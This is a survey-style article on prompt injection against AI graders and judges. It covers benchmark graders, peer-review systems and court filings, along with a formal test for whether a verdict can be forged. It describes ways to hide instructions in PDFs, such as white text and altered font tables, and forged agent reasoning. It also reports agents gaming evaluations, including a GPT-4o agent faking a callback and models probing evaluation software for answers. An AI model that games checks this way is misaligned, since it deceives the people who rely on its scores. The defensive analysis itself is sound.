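# Threat models for attacks on LLM evaluators: who controls the injected content and which defences each case needs

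## What an LLM evaluator reads and who writes it

An LLM evaluator, or LLM judge, is a large language model that scores, ranks or accepts work by a person or another model. The candidate is whoever did the work, such as a student, job applicant, model or agent, and the submission is the work itself. Anyone who writes part of what the evaluator reads may be able to steer its verdict, and in most systems several parties write different parts.

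Developers often use LLM evaluators to grade benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which they compare models. BrowseComp-Plus, for instance, tests agents on questions that take long searches to answer. In the set-up that *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) describes, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, receives the question, the agent's final response and a reference answer in a single message, and writes whether the response is correct. A program then searches that reply for the exact string "correct: yes" and scores the agent 1 if the string is there and 0 otherwise. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual test for browsing agents, has a grading prompt with nearly the same wording.

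Developers also use evaluators to train models. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) introduces CUAJudge, which gives each recorded attempt by an agent a pass-or-fail reward that the agent learns from. The evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) is itself an agent. After the candidate stops work, the evaluator opens the saved files and can inspect the candidate's workspace with a shell and a browser. If the task was to export a PDF, for example, it checks that the file exists and compares the contents with the source. Its reports help to select the attempts used for training. A wrong verdict in such a system misstates how good a model is and also becomes part of what the next version learns from.

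Schools and conferences have started to use evaluators on human work. Universities are exploring AI marking to relieve pressure on staff, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). Jung (2026), in *Korea considers using AI to grade CSAT essay answers*, reported that South Korea's presidential education commission was weighing AI marking for the national college entrance exam. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in peer review so far. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, all within a day and for less than a dollar a paper. These reviews carried no scores and replaced no human reviewer. Of the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.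 An author who swayed that review would therefore have gained much less than a developer who sways the BrowseComp-Plus grader, because that grader's output is the whole score.

### Scoring one submission and comparing two

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of the research, define an LLM judge as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

Here $X_n$ is the set of $n$ submissions, $C$ is the evaluation context, $P_\theta$ is the evaluation function that a language model with parameters $\theta$ computes, and $R$ is the result, which may be a score, a label, a ranking or a written assessment. The main part of $C$ is the evaluation prompt, the fixed instructions into which the system inserts the submissions. It includes the rubric, the written criteria for the judgment. When $n = 1$, the judge gives the submission an absolute score (pointwise judging).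 When $n = 2$, it picks the better one (pairwise judging), and when $n > 2$, it ranks them.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states the attacker's goal separately for scoring and pairwise judges. Against a scoring judge, the attacker looks for a response that makes the top score the judge's most probable output. Against a pairwise judge, the attacker needs a response that the judge prefers to an honest one.

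Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the score or verdict as the attacker intended. Each study sets its own threshold for success, so a rate of 60% can mean quite different amounts of damage in two papers. Li and colleagues start from answers that they have checked to be poor. In their scoring tests, any rise in the score counts as a success, even if the answer would still fail. In their pairwise tests, the poor answer has to beat the reference answer. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, count a change of at least two points, or a changed verdict in a comparison.

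### A browsing agent and its judge

Suppose a benchmark question asks what year a small-town museum opened. A browsing agent (a language model that searches the web and opens pages on its own) visits several sites and finds the museum's home page. It answers with a year and a sentence quoted from that page. A judge then reads the rubric, the question, the reference answer, the agent's answer and the trace.

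The trace is the record of what the agent did and saw. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of judges for web agents, treats it as a series of observations with the agent's reasoning and an action between each one and the next. An observation might be a screenshot or a text version of the page, and an action might be a click. Each action leads to the next observation, and the trace starts and ends with an observation. The agent produces the reasoning and actions, while the observations mostly contain text written by other people.

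The BrowseComp-Plus grader never receives a trace, but judges that decide whether an agent completed a task generally need one, though some receive more of it than others. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six methods. One gives the judge every screenshot with the agent's taps marked in red, while another can give it only the last screen and the code that describes its layout. The Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), attends to all the screenshots. This makes it more reliable on long tasks, but also exposes it to content from every page the agent opened, including pages unrelated to the answer.

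### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone places in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction, against the operator's wishes. The term dates from 2022. David C's 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives an example involving an LLM evaluator. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one applicant hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the data it was scoring as a command.

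SQL injection exploits a similar flaw in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. However, a database engine distinguishes commands from stored values, and a programmer can make it keep them apart. A language model receives a single stream of text and predicts each token, or word fragment, from everything before it. The function above lists $X_n$ and $C$ as separate arguments, but the model receives them joined in that stream.

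Developers try to restore the distinction with role tags, which label a stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these tags. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages in different tags, so that a probe could learn only what the tag contributed. They then put an entire ordinary conversation about gardening inside the user tag. The probe still gave passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning, the same as when the tags were correct.

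The effect also shows up in behaviour. When Ye and colleagues inserted forged reasoning into harmful requests, the attack worked 61% of the time, compared with 10% after they reworded the same arguments to remove the characteristic style. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. These experiments didn't test grading, but if the results carry over, an evaluator could give a passage in a submission that sounds like a rubric or a half-written verdict some of the authority of a real one.

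Writers on security distinguish direct injection, where the attacker is the system's own user, from indirect injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in an indirect injection: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker writes into the outside source and need not be present when the agent reads it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) adds that the injected text enters during normal operation, since web agents routinely combine trusted prompts with untrusted pages.

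The distinction between direct and indirect attacks is less useful for evaluators than one might expect. An evaluator's user is the exam board, conference or laboratory that runs it. A candidate who hides an instruction in an essay is an outsider to that system, and so is the owner of a website that an agent happened to quote. Both attacks are therefore indirect, although the attackers have little else in common.

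### Why evaluators are a special case

An LLM evaluator cannot ignore the submission it judges, whereas an assistant that books a flight can ignore most of the text on the airline's page and still do its job. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context-dependent tasks" for work in which an agent is allowed to decide its next step from what it finds along the way, and argues that research on injection has largely overlooked such tasks. Evaluation is an extreme example, because the judge has to read the untrusted text closely and its score is useful only if it depends on that text.

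This blurs the line between an attack and an ordinary submission. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, an observer can at least see that an instruction on the page to upload a password file is foreign to the task. Sentences in an essay can range from normal rhetoric, such as announcing that the argument is now complete, to injections that tell the marker which grade to give. Many fall between the two, and a judge that treats them all as suspect will mark down honest writers.

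Some attacks contain no instructions. Li and colleagues tested fifteen attack methods, and two of the simplest were an empty response and a translation repeated 128 times. Other attacks use automated search to find strings that raise the score, whether or not the strings make sense to a human. An attacker may also need a grader to write only a single word, whereas one who hijacks an email assistant may need it to carry out a chain of actions.

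### Five questions about an attacker

A threat model for an LLM evaluator describes what an attacker can write, what they know, how often they can try, what they want, and whether anyone can identify and punish them.

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who writes only one response and has no access to the judge's prompt, its parameters or competing candidates' answers. They call this a content-author attack, in which the attacker is an authorised submitter whose text reaches the judge unchanged. Maloyan and Namiot contrast it with a system-prompt attack, in which someone has compromised the judge's instructions, and hold that the two need different defences.

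*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists four capabilities for attackers on generative AI. Training data control means inserting or altering examples that the model learns from. Query access means sending inputs to the model and seeing its outputs. Resource control means changing documents or web pages that the model will read at run time, and model control means changing the model's parameters. All four apply to LLM judges, but resource control covers very different cases. A student's essay, a museum's home page and a rubric stored in an editable file are all documents that the judge reads at run time, but an attacker who controls the rubric has far more power than one who controls a single essay.

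NIST's scale of attacker knowledge runs from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, through grey-box attacks to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows almost nothing. For an evaluator, it helps to assess knowledge of the prompt, the model and any defence separately, because an attacker often knows one and not the others. The scoring code and prompt for BrowseComp-Plus came from an earlier project, and the grader is a commercial model, so a developer can learn all about the judge before entering. A student sitting an exam, however, may not know that a model will mark it.

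The number of attempts matters because many attacks improve by trial and error. An exam allows one attempt, while a commercial judge with a public interface, such as the one on Alibaba Cloud's PAI platform that Li and colleagues attacked, allows as many as the attacker will pay for. Attackers also learn more from each attempt on some interfaces than on others. Some return only a score, while others reveal the probabilities behind it, which makes the search for a working attack more efficient. A model in training is an extreme case, because the judge scores its output repeatedly and each score adjusts its behaviour. An attacker who has the evaluation prompt and can run the same model can replace repeated attempts with private testing and submit once.

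Most attackers want to raise one score. NIST calls making a system produce the attacker's preferred output an integrity violation, and Wang and colleagues class 30 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed under integrity. Another aim is to lower a rival's score. In a pairwise comparison, a win for the attacker's submission is already a loss for the rival's, but a scoring judge reads each submission alone, so the attacker needs a way to get text into the rival's evaluation. A website owner has one whenever the rival's agent visits the site. Sabotage can also be easier than promotion. The BrowseComp-Plus program gives 0 whenever the judge's reply lacks the expected string, so injected text that only garbles the reply would fail a correct answer. An attacker may also want to corrupt training, for example so that a shopping agent earns rewards for choosing a certain shop. That attacker cares far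 more about the pattern across many verdicts than about any single one.

Less has been written about whether anyone can punish the attacker. NIST classifies attacks by type of system, stage, goal, capability and knowledge. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) labels them by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Neither scheme includes accountability, which is understandable when the typical attacker is a stranger on the internet. But a candidate such as a student or a scientific author submits under a name that the organiser knows and has a degree or a career to lose. A company that enters a benchmark has a reputation to lose. The owner of a web page may be anonymous, and a model in training can be penalised only through its reward.

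### Who writes each input

In the museum example, the judge's inputs have the following writers.

| What the judge reads | Who normally writes it | Attacker who could write it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and other fixed instructions | The organisation that runs the evaluation | An insider or intruder with access to the judge's configuration |
| Question | The benchmark's authors | A contributor of tasks, or an insider |
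| Reference answer | The benchmark's authors or their annotators | A contributor of answers, or an insider |
| Agent's answer, in its own words | The agent | The agent's developer, or a model that has learned to exploit the judge |
| Quotation inside the answer | The museum's web editor | A third-party supplier: the site's owner, or anyone who can post on it |
| Reasoning and actions in the trace | The agent | The agent's developer, or a model that has learned to exploit the judge |
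| Pages and tool results in the trace | Website owners and tool providers | A third-party supplier, or the developer if the developer records the trace |

A third-party supplier is neither the candidate nor the evaluator, but their content still reaches the evaluator. In the example, the evaluator receives the supplier's words twice, once in the trace and once in the agent's answer. The BrowseComp-Plus prompt has a single field for the response, and nothing in that field shows which words are the agent's and which are the museum's. An honest agent that accurately quotes a hostile passage will therefore pass it to the evaluator as part of its own answer.

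The trace raises a similar problem when the developer runs the agent and submits the log, because the developer can then write every line of it, including text that appears to come from a website. If the organiser runs the agent and records what it saw, the developer cannot alter the page contents.

Judges that do their own research read still more. The AAAI-26 system had a web search tool for the stage that assessed a paper's significance, and the results of each stage went into the prompts for later stages. The NorthCUA evaluator can open files in the workspace the candidate has just used, and the candidate may have written those files. So it is more useful to think in terms of channels than fields. A channel is a route by which information reaches the evaluator, and it is defined by who can write to it, whatever its label in the prompt. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security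 Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) uses the same idea as the basis for a formal test of whether an attacker can forge a verdict.

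## A test for whether an attacker can forge a verdict

Automated security scanners face much the same problem as LLM evaluators. A scanner sends a trial attack to a website and decides from the response whether the attack worked, so its verdict depends on text from somebody else's server. Fujiyama and Shamim studied a scanning pipeline that produces two kinds of verdict. LLM judges produce an assessment, which the pipeline shows to the operator as a probability. If a fixed rule detects a particular observation, such as two identical responses, the pipeline labels the finding as confirmed.

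Practitioners often trust fixed rules more than a language model's judgement. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, notes that real vulnerabilities are rare, so even a fairly accurate test raises mostly false alarms. Asking a language model whether a vulnerability was real gave very high false-positive rates, so he preferred to have the model supply evidence that ordinary code could check. Fujiyama and Shamim considered an attacker who wants to cause a false alarm. An attacker who can produce confirmed findings at will can send a security team after flaws that don't exist.

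### Two conditions for forgery

The test has two parts. For a decision $D$, $R(D) = 1$ if input that the attacker controls reaches the decision, and $K(D) = 1$ if the attacker can know the decisive value, meaning the value that turns the verdict. Otherwise each is 0. Their product is

$$G(D) = R(D) \times K(D)$$

and the verdict is forgeable when $G = 1$. An auditor can establish both parts from the source code and a description of the attacker, before anyone attempts an attack.

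The attacker in the main study controls the response the scanner reads, including its status code and headers. A compromised supplier of data to the website could have this control. The attacker cannot see the random values the scanner generates for each run, contact the tester's servers, or change what the real website has stored.

One rule searches a website's response for any of twelve marker words to check whether the site gives sensitive data to visitors who haven't logged in. The attacker writes the response, so $R = 1$. The markers are in the code and easy to guess, so $K = 1$ and the verdict is forgeable. Fujiyama and Shamim added a sentence to harmless responses stating that no password is returned to the client. The rule then reported a leak in 88% of the cases it had previously cleared, although a person would read the sentence as reassurance.

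One check that waits for a callback uses *Burp Collaborator*, PortSwigger's service for security testers. The scanner sends a website a request containing an address on Collaborator's server. If the website has certain flaws, it contacts that address, and the scanner checks the server for any contact. The verdict doesn't depend on the text of the response, so $R = 0$. The attacker never sees the request and doesn't know the address, so $K = 0$ as well, and nothing the attacker writes in the response can forge the verdict.

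An attacker cannot forge a verdict if even one of the conditions for forgery fails. For example, a scanner can plant a random string in its request and search for that string in the response. The attacker's text still reaches the decision, but it cannot contain a string that the attacker has never seen.

For an LLM judge, Fujiyama and Shamim set both values to 1. The judge reads the attacker's text, and many different passages could change its verdict, so the defender has no short list of decisive values to keep secret. The test therefore gives the same result for every judge that reads attacker-written text, and only experiments can show which judges are harder to fool.

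### How well the test predicted successful attacks

Fujiyama and Shamim forged verdicts from nine of the pipeline's fifteen fixed checks but could not forge the other six. Each of the nine relied on text or structure that the attacker could write. The other six relied on a secret generated by the tester, a callback, or a separate request to see what the server had stored. The length of a check's list of markers and thresholds made no difference. A check with fourteen entries withstood attack, and the attack succeeded against one with a single time limit.

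They had derived the test from these fifteen checks, so its good fit to them proved little. They then took sixteen checks from six other modules and recorded a prediction for each from its source code before writing any attacks. The attacks forged verdicts on all twelve checks predicted to be forgeable and failed on the other four.

That perfect score depends on a change they made after one prediction failed. Their original attacker could not insert a line break into the text. They then allowed line breaks and applied this wider assumption to all seven checks in that module. Against the original attacker, the test was right on 13 of 16 checks (81.2%). In all three errors, the test called a check forgeable but the attacker failed to forge it, so the test erred on the side of caution.

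Fujiyama and Shamim also ran the test on 11,137 public templates for Nuclei, an open-source scanner. The templates contained 12,203 checks by 1,611 contributors. Fujiyama and Shamim could score 10,925 of the checks, and the test was right on 99.9% of those. They forged 10,325 and failed to forge 15 that the test had classified as forgeable. The other 585 were outside the attacker's reach.

This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because calling every check forgeable would have been right 94.5% of the time. The 585 checks resisted by definition, since the simulated attacker could not write to the channels they read. The attacks also ran against each check's written specification, not against live websites. The more telling result is that 95.8% of the public checks read only what the scanned website itself writes, which leaves them exposed.

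### How much text the attacker needs

A forgeable check may still be expensive to forge. To measure the cost, Fujiyama and Shamim varied the attacker's budget $\alpha$, the length of the text that the attacker may add as a share of the response. For each budget they calculated the share of cases in which the attack produced a false confirmation:

$$F(\alpha) = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists p \in P : |p| \le \alpha\,|b(x)|,\; A(x \oplus p) = \text{confirm}\right]$$

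Here $N$ is a set of cases that the check $A$ correctly declined before any attack. $P$ is a list of prepared attack texts, $|b(x)|$ is the length of the original response, and $x \oplus p$ is the response with the attack text inserted. A case counts as forged if at least one text within the budget works. The breakpoint is the budget at which the curve completes half its total rise.

This curve covers 147 cases and 13 budgets. The marker rule broke at a budget of 2% of the response, or about six characters at the median length. The eight LLM judges were open-weight (downloadable) models with 6.7 to 16 billion parameters. Five of them broke, at a median budget of 50%, or about 157 characters.

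The rule fails so early because one marker is enough, whatever else the response contains, and the shortest markers are three letters long. A judge can weigh a suspicious sentence against the rest of the response, which probably explains why the attacker had to write more to forge its verdict. The verdict labelled as having the strongest evidence was therefore the easiest to forge.

The 50% figure is not a safe limit. It excludes three judges whose curves stayed nearly flat, and the other five differed widely. Gemma 2 9B broke at 10%. Llama 3.1 8B broke at 50% but eventually confirmed 84% of the false findings, while Qwen 2.5 14B never confirmed much more than 22%. Model size did not predict robustness.

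The curves also came from a fixed list of attack texts, so a more inventive attacker could do better. When Fujiyama and Shamim searched for the shortest text that worked in each case, they fooled four judges on eight or nine of twelve cases each. The median length of these texts was between 20 and 79 characters, depending on the judge. One of the four, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, failed on eight cases even though its curve had been flat.

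Lengths given as a share of the response are also hard to apply to other kinds of work. If 157 characters are half of a typical response, that response is only about 300 characters long. A 79-character passage would be a tiny fraction of a ten-page essay, and the study did not test whether it would still work there.

Tests on newer commercial models suggest that controlling a small share of the text can be enough. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) tested attacks on models that answer users' questions after reading a page of reviews about jeep tours. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with 4 hostile reviews out of 120, or 3.3% of the page, and 78% of the time with 32, a difference well within chance. The study covered only two models, and they were recommending products and services, not grading. But Fujiyama and Shamim tested no commercial models, so their 50% is weak evidence about the judges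 that large organisations are likely to use.

### Moving the evidence out of reach

A more careful rule did not solve the problem. Fujiyama and Shamim compared six versions of the check for leaked data. Two matched words and gave the wrong verdict on the sentence about passwords. Two parsed the response as structured data and were unaffected by the sentence, but a single injected field made them give the wrong verdict in 80% of cases. The last two looked for values shaped like a password or key. Ordinary prose did not trigger them, but they flagged 79% and 66% of harmless responses because identifiers and checksums look much like passwords and keys. The problem was in the task itself, since every version had to decide from text that the attacker could write.

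Adding a panel of LLM judges to the rule, so that a finding passed if either confirmed it, raised the attack success rate from 97% to 99%. Attacks against the panel alone succeeded 6% of the time.

The defence that worked moved the decisive evidence to a channel that the attacker cannot write to. Under the new policy, the pipeline confirms a finding if at least one check with $G = 0$ or at least two forgeable checks detect it. Over 1,932 attacks, the attack success rate fell from 97% to 0%.

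But the policy reduced sensitivity, the share of real findings it confirms, from 100% to 18% on 39 findings from actual scans. Most of these findings had triggered only one check, and the policy required two. Sensitivity stayed at 100% on five findings that the researchers had constructed.

The checks with $G = 0$ confirmed none of the 39 findings by themselves, so the whole 18% came from pairs of forgeable checks. Requiring two of them makes an attack harder but doesn't remove the attacker's access. Under a different rule that combined three conditions, one forged status code satisfied all three in 58% of 200 cases, and three forged fields did so every time. An attack aimed at two checks at once might therefore achieve more than 0%.

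The drop in sensitivity is also uncertain because findings were counted as real based on the pipeline's own checks, including some that the researchers later forged. The old rules therefore scored 100% by construction, and some of the findings left unconfirmed under the new policy may have been false. The researchers prepared 50 cases for human experts to label but had not collected their labels. Most of the evidence came from a single application, and one of the two researchers works for the company that develops the pipeline.

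Adding a third verdict, "escalate", recovered all the lost findings, and attack success stayed at 0%. The pipeline refers a case to an analyst if any check detects something but the evidence doesn't meet the new standard. It referred 97% of the attacked cases and none of the clean ones.

Fujiyama and Shamim conclude that the escalate verdict uses analysts' time only during an attack. By their own figures, however, it also refers the other 82% of real findings to a person. An attacker can use it to waste staff time too, and a university with 10,000 essays to mark would have few people to spare. The escalate verdict works best where real findings are rare or several independent checks can confirm them.

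It also matters who decides to escalate. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested LLM judges that could label a factual claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four judges each labelled between 21.3% and 48% of the claims supported or refuted, though the instructions forbade this. When Xu asked two of them separately whether the evidence was mixed, they identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Offering a judge a third verdict therefore doesn't ensure that it will use it, so it matters that fixed code decides when to escalate in the scanning pipeline.

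*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has the judge search the web when it is unsure, then abstain and flag the case for human review if it is still unsure. The uncertainty threshold is set using human-labelled examples to keep the risk of a wrong verdict below a chosen limit. This suits cases that are difficult but involve no attack. However, an attacker may make the judge confident in a wrong verdict, and the web search exposes the judge to content from more third parties. A policy based on the source of the evidence would escalate such a case regardless of the judge's confidence.

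### When the tested party is the attacker

The protection depends on the attacker being someone other than the owner of the scanned website. The website receives the scanner's request, which contains the callback address and any random string generated for that run. Its owner can contact the address directly or copy the string into the response, so both $R$ and $K$ become 1 without any change to the check. When Fujiyama and Shamim repeated the Nuclei analysis with the website as the attacker, they forged 569 more checks, leaving none that the attacker could not forge.

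The value of $G$ therefore depends on both the check and the attacker, and evidence that is sound against one attacker can be worthless against another. This is the study's most important result for LLM evaluators, because the candidate is usually in the website's position. It receives the task, produces most of the evidence, and gains from a false pass.

Some website owners already forge results for scanners. metrictower's *funnypot-core* is free software for running decoys that waste intruders' time. It recognises a probe from the Nuclei scanner and sends back the response that the scanner's template checks for. According to its documentation, it can do this for about 6,300 of 11,196 templates.

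An AI agent has also forged a callback. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes a test in which agents had to make a vulnerable web application contact an outside server. The checker recorded only whether the server had received a visit, so an agent based on GPT-4o visited it directly. Accepting traffic only from the application fixed this, because the organisers ran the application themselves and the agent could get a message through only by doing what the task required. Someone who scans a stranger's website does not have that control over the application.

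Secrets can also leak, which turns $K$ from 0 to 1. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, an agent has to find a hidden string. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in 2025 that agents had retrieved some of these strings from solutions posted online. In another case, someone had accidentally left the string in a configuration file that the agents could open. Some models look for such leaks on purpose. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one common form of cheating was to probe the evaluation software for the solution. An organiser who relies on a secret therefore has to consider everything the candidate can read, including the internet.

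### Applying the test to the museum example

The judge in the museum example is a language model, so $K = 1$ for any input an attacker can write, and we only need to find $R$. The table gives $R$ for three attackers, assuming that the organiser runs the agent and records the trace.

| What the judge reads | Agent's developer | Owner of the museum's website | Insider who can edit the rubric and task files |
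|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Question | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent's answer, in its own words | 1 | 0, unless the page steers the agent | 0 |
| Quotation inside the answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reasoning and actions in the trace | 1 | 0, unless the page steers the agent | 0 |
| Pages and tool results in the trace | 0, unless the agent visits a site the developer controls | 1 | 0 |

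All three attackers can forge the verdict because each can write to at least one input. The organiser can't keep attackers out of every input, since a judge has to read the answer to grade it, but can choose which evidence determines the verdict.

For a question about a year, a program could compare the agent's year with the reference answer. The developer still controls the agent's answer, so $R = 1$, but $K = 0$ as long as the reference answer stays secret. Finding that year is also what the task is meant to test. The comparison is weaker if candidates can enter repeatedly, because there are few plausible years to guess. It does not protect against an insider who can change the reference answer. The owner of the museum's website can also still put the wrong year on the page and make an honest agent fail. Fujiyama and Shamim's study covers only false confirmations, so it does not address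 that kind of sabotage.

A program that reads the judge's output should be examined in the same way. The BrowseComp-Plus program searches the judge's reply for a fixed string that anyone can look up. If the judge repeats part of the submission in its reply, the program searches that text too, so a candidate could pass by including the string in its submission, without persuading the judge.

An agent's written reasoning can still mislead a judge that also sees observations the agent could not alter. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on 800 recorded attempts at web tasks by rewriting the agent's reasoning and leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one attempt, the agent had selected 31 March when the user wanted 30 March. The judge identified the error in the original trace, but passed the attempt when the reasoning was rewritten to say that the date was correct.

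Rewriting the agent's reasoning to include made-up progress raised the rate of false passes by 20 to 30 percentage points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Models that were better at interpreting images were less affected. Telling the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase for GPT-4o from 27 points to 18. Leaving the reasoning out of the judge's input would set $R$ to 0 for that channel, but the judge would also lose any useful information in honest reasoning.

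When a task leaves a result in a program or file, code can inspect the result and ignore the agent's account of it. In *OpenComputer* (2026), code that read the application's state after the agent finished agreed with human graders on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge that read the trace agreed on 95. Neither was under attack, so direct inspection can improve ordinary accuracy as well as security. The museum question leaves no such result to inspect.

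The quotation is the closest parallel to the scanned website. The organiser could fetch the museum's page and confirm that the quoted sentence appears there, which would catch a developer whose agent invents quotations. This check would not help against the website's owner, who wrote the quoted page. To check the owner's claim, the organiser needs a source the owner doesn't write, such as a newspaper report of the museum's opening.

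## Authors of submitted work: papers, essays, applications and court filings

Someone who submits a paper, essay, job application or court filing controls all the text the evaluator judges, but little else. They usually cannot see the evaluation prompt, get one attempt or a few, and submit under a name, so the organiser can penalise them. *ChatGPT* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes this threat model for peer review.

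An author who gets only one attempt can still rehearse the attack on a public model first. Gharami and colleagues summarise an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on 100 conference submissions, in which rehearsing against a stand-in reviewer pushed ratings close to the maximum within a few rounds. The resulting attacks also partly worked on other models.

### What the page shows and what the model reads

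Most papers and filings arrive as PDFs, which specify the characters on each page and their font, size, colour and position. A person sees the page as a viewer draws it, but many reviewing systems use a text extractor, which collects the characters and discards their appearance. White text on a white background is therefore invisible to a person but reaches the model as ordinary text.

A more careful author can hide an instruction without leaving a blank area. Each font contains a table that links character codes to shapes. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) changed this table so that the codes of a hidden instruction appeared on the page as a harmless copyright notice. A person sees the notice, but a text extractor reads the codes and passes on the instruction.

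In May 2026, the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts (CIJMG) gave Brazilian judges an official list of further methods in *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). The list includes comments in a file's metadata and instructions in captions, references or the last pages of a long document. An organiser who compared the visible page with the extracted text would find different things depending on the method.

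| Method | What a person sees | What the extractor passes on | Does the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White or tiny text | Blank space | The instruction | Yes |
| Altered font | Harmless words | The instruction | Yes, because the words differ |
| Comment in the file's metadata | Nothing | The instruction, if the tool reads metadata | Only if the comparison covers metadata |
| Visible instruction in a caption or appendix | The instruction, if they read that far | The same words | No |

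### Effects on grades and reviews

Recent leading models mostly ignore simple injections when they grade. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, a Wharton School report, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers in four subjects and 72 longer research papers. Each paper had one clean version and six with an injection, which was either a single sentence or a long paragraph claiming authority over all other instructions, placed at the beginning, middle or end. Each model graded every version ten times, marking five criteria from 0 to 2 for a total out of 10.

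The injections raised scores from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, leading models when the study began, by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. They raised scores from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, by nearly 20 percentage points, enough to move an essay from 5 to almost 7. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among the newer models, because injections at the beginning or middle of the longer papers raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points. Injections at the end of those papers had no effect on its scores.

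The models almost never mentioned the injection. The three newer ones did so in 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, which barely changed its grades, did so in 0.1%. Models mentioned the short injection, which had no instruction to hide it, in only 2.3% of trials. They mentioned the long one in 0.6%, perhaps partly because it included such an instruction. An organiser who uses a resistant model therefore usually gets a sound grade but no sign that the author tried to cheat.

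The injections in these trials were simple plain text. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested the altered font on 898 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Twelve models reviewed each paper twice, once clean and once with a short hidden instruction at the top asking for a positive review. The table covers seven of the models and gives the percentage of papers that rose to 8 or more out of 10 with the instruction, among those the same model scored below 8 without it.

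| Reviewer model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1 | 91.9 | 25.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.6 | 70.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 63.3 | 71.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2 | 47.4 | 25.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Wanjura and colleagues warn against using small models for important grading, but size and age explain only some of the differences in this table. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite are both small models from 2026, but the hidden instruction raised no papers to a score of 8 with GPT-5.4-mini and about two thirds of them with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Organisers therefore have to test the specific model they plan to use.

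Some of the percentages are based on few papers, because lenient reviewers left few low scores for an attack to raise. Qwen3.5-9B gave scores below 8 to fewer than 10% of the papers from either ICLR conference. Llama-3.3-70B gave at least 93% of papers an 8 or higher without any attack, so an author facing that reviewer would have little reason to cheat.

A review can also become gentler while its score stays the same. Of the papers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had scored below 8, 39% received fewer negative remarks in their injected version. The study compared only one clean review with one injected review for each paper, so some of this difference may be ordinary variation.

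The best position for an injection depends on the model. In a separate test on Gemini-3-Flash, an instruction at the bottom of the paper worked best and raised 87% of low-scoring papers to a score of 8 or more. The same position had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro in the Wharton trials. An author who doesn't know which model will read the paper can't be sure which position will work best, but they can use several.

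### Cases in court

In July 2026 a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit hid notes to AI systems in his filings. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the notes were in white three-point type and told any model reading them to agree with the filing. According to *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (LawFuel, 2026), they also told models to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as mistaken. Someone at the court, rather than software, caught the notes after noticing that two documents had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings.

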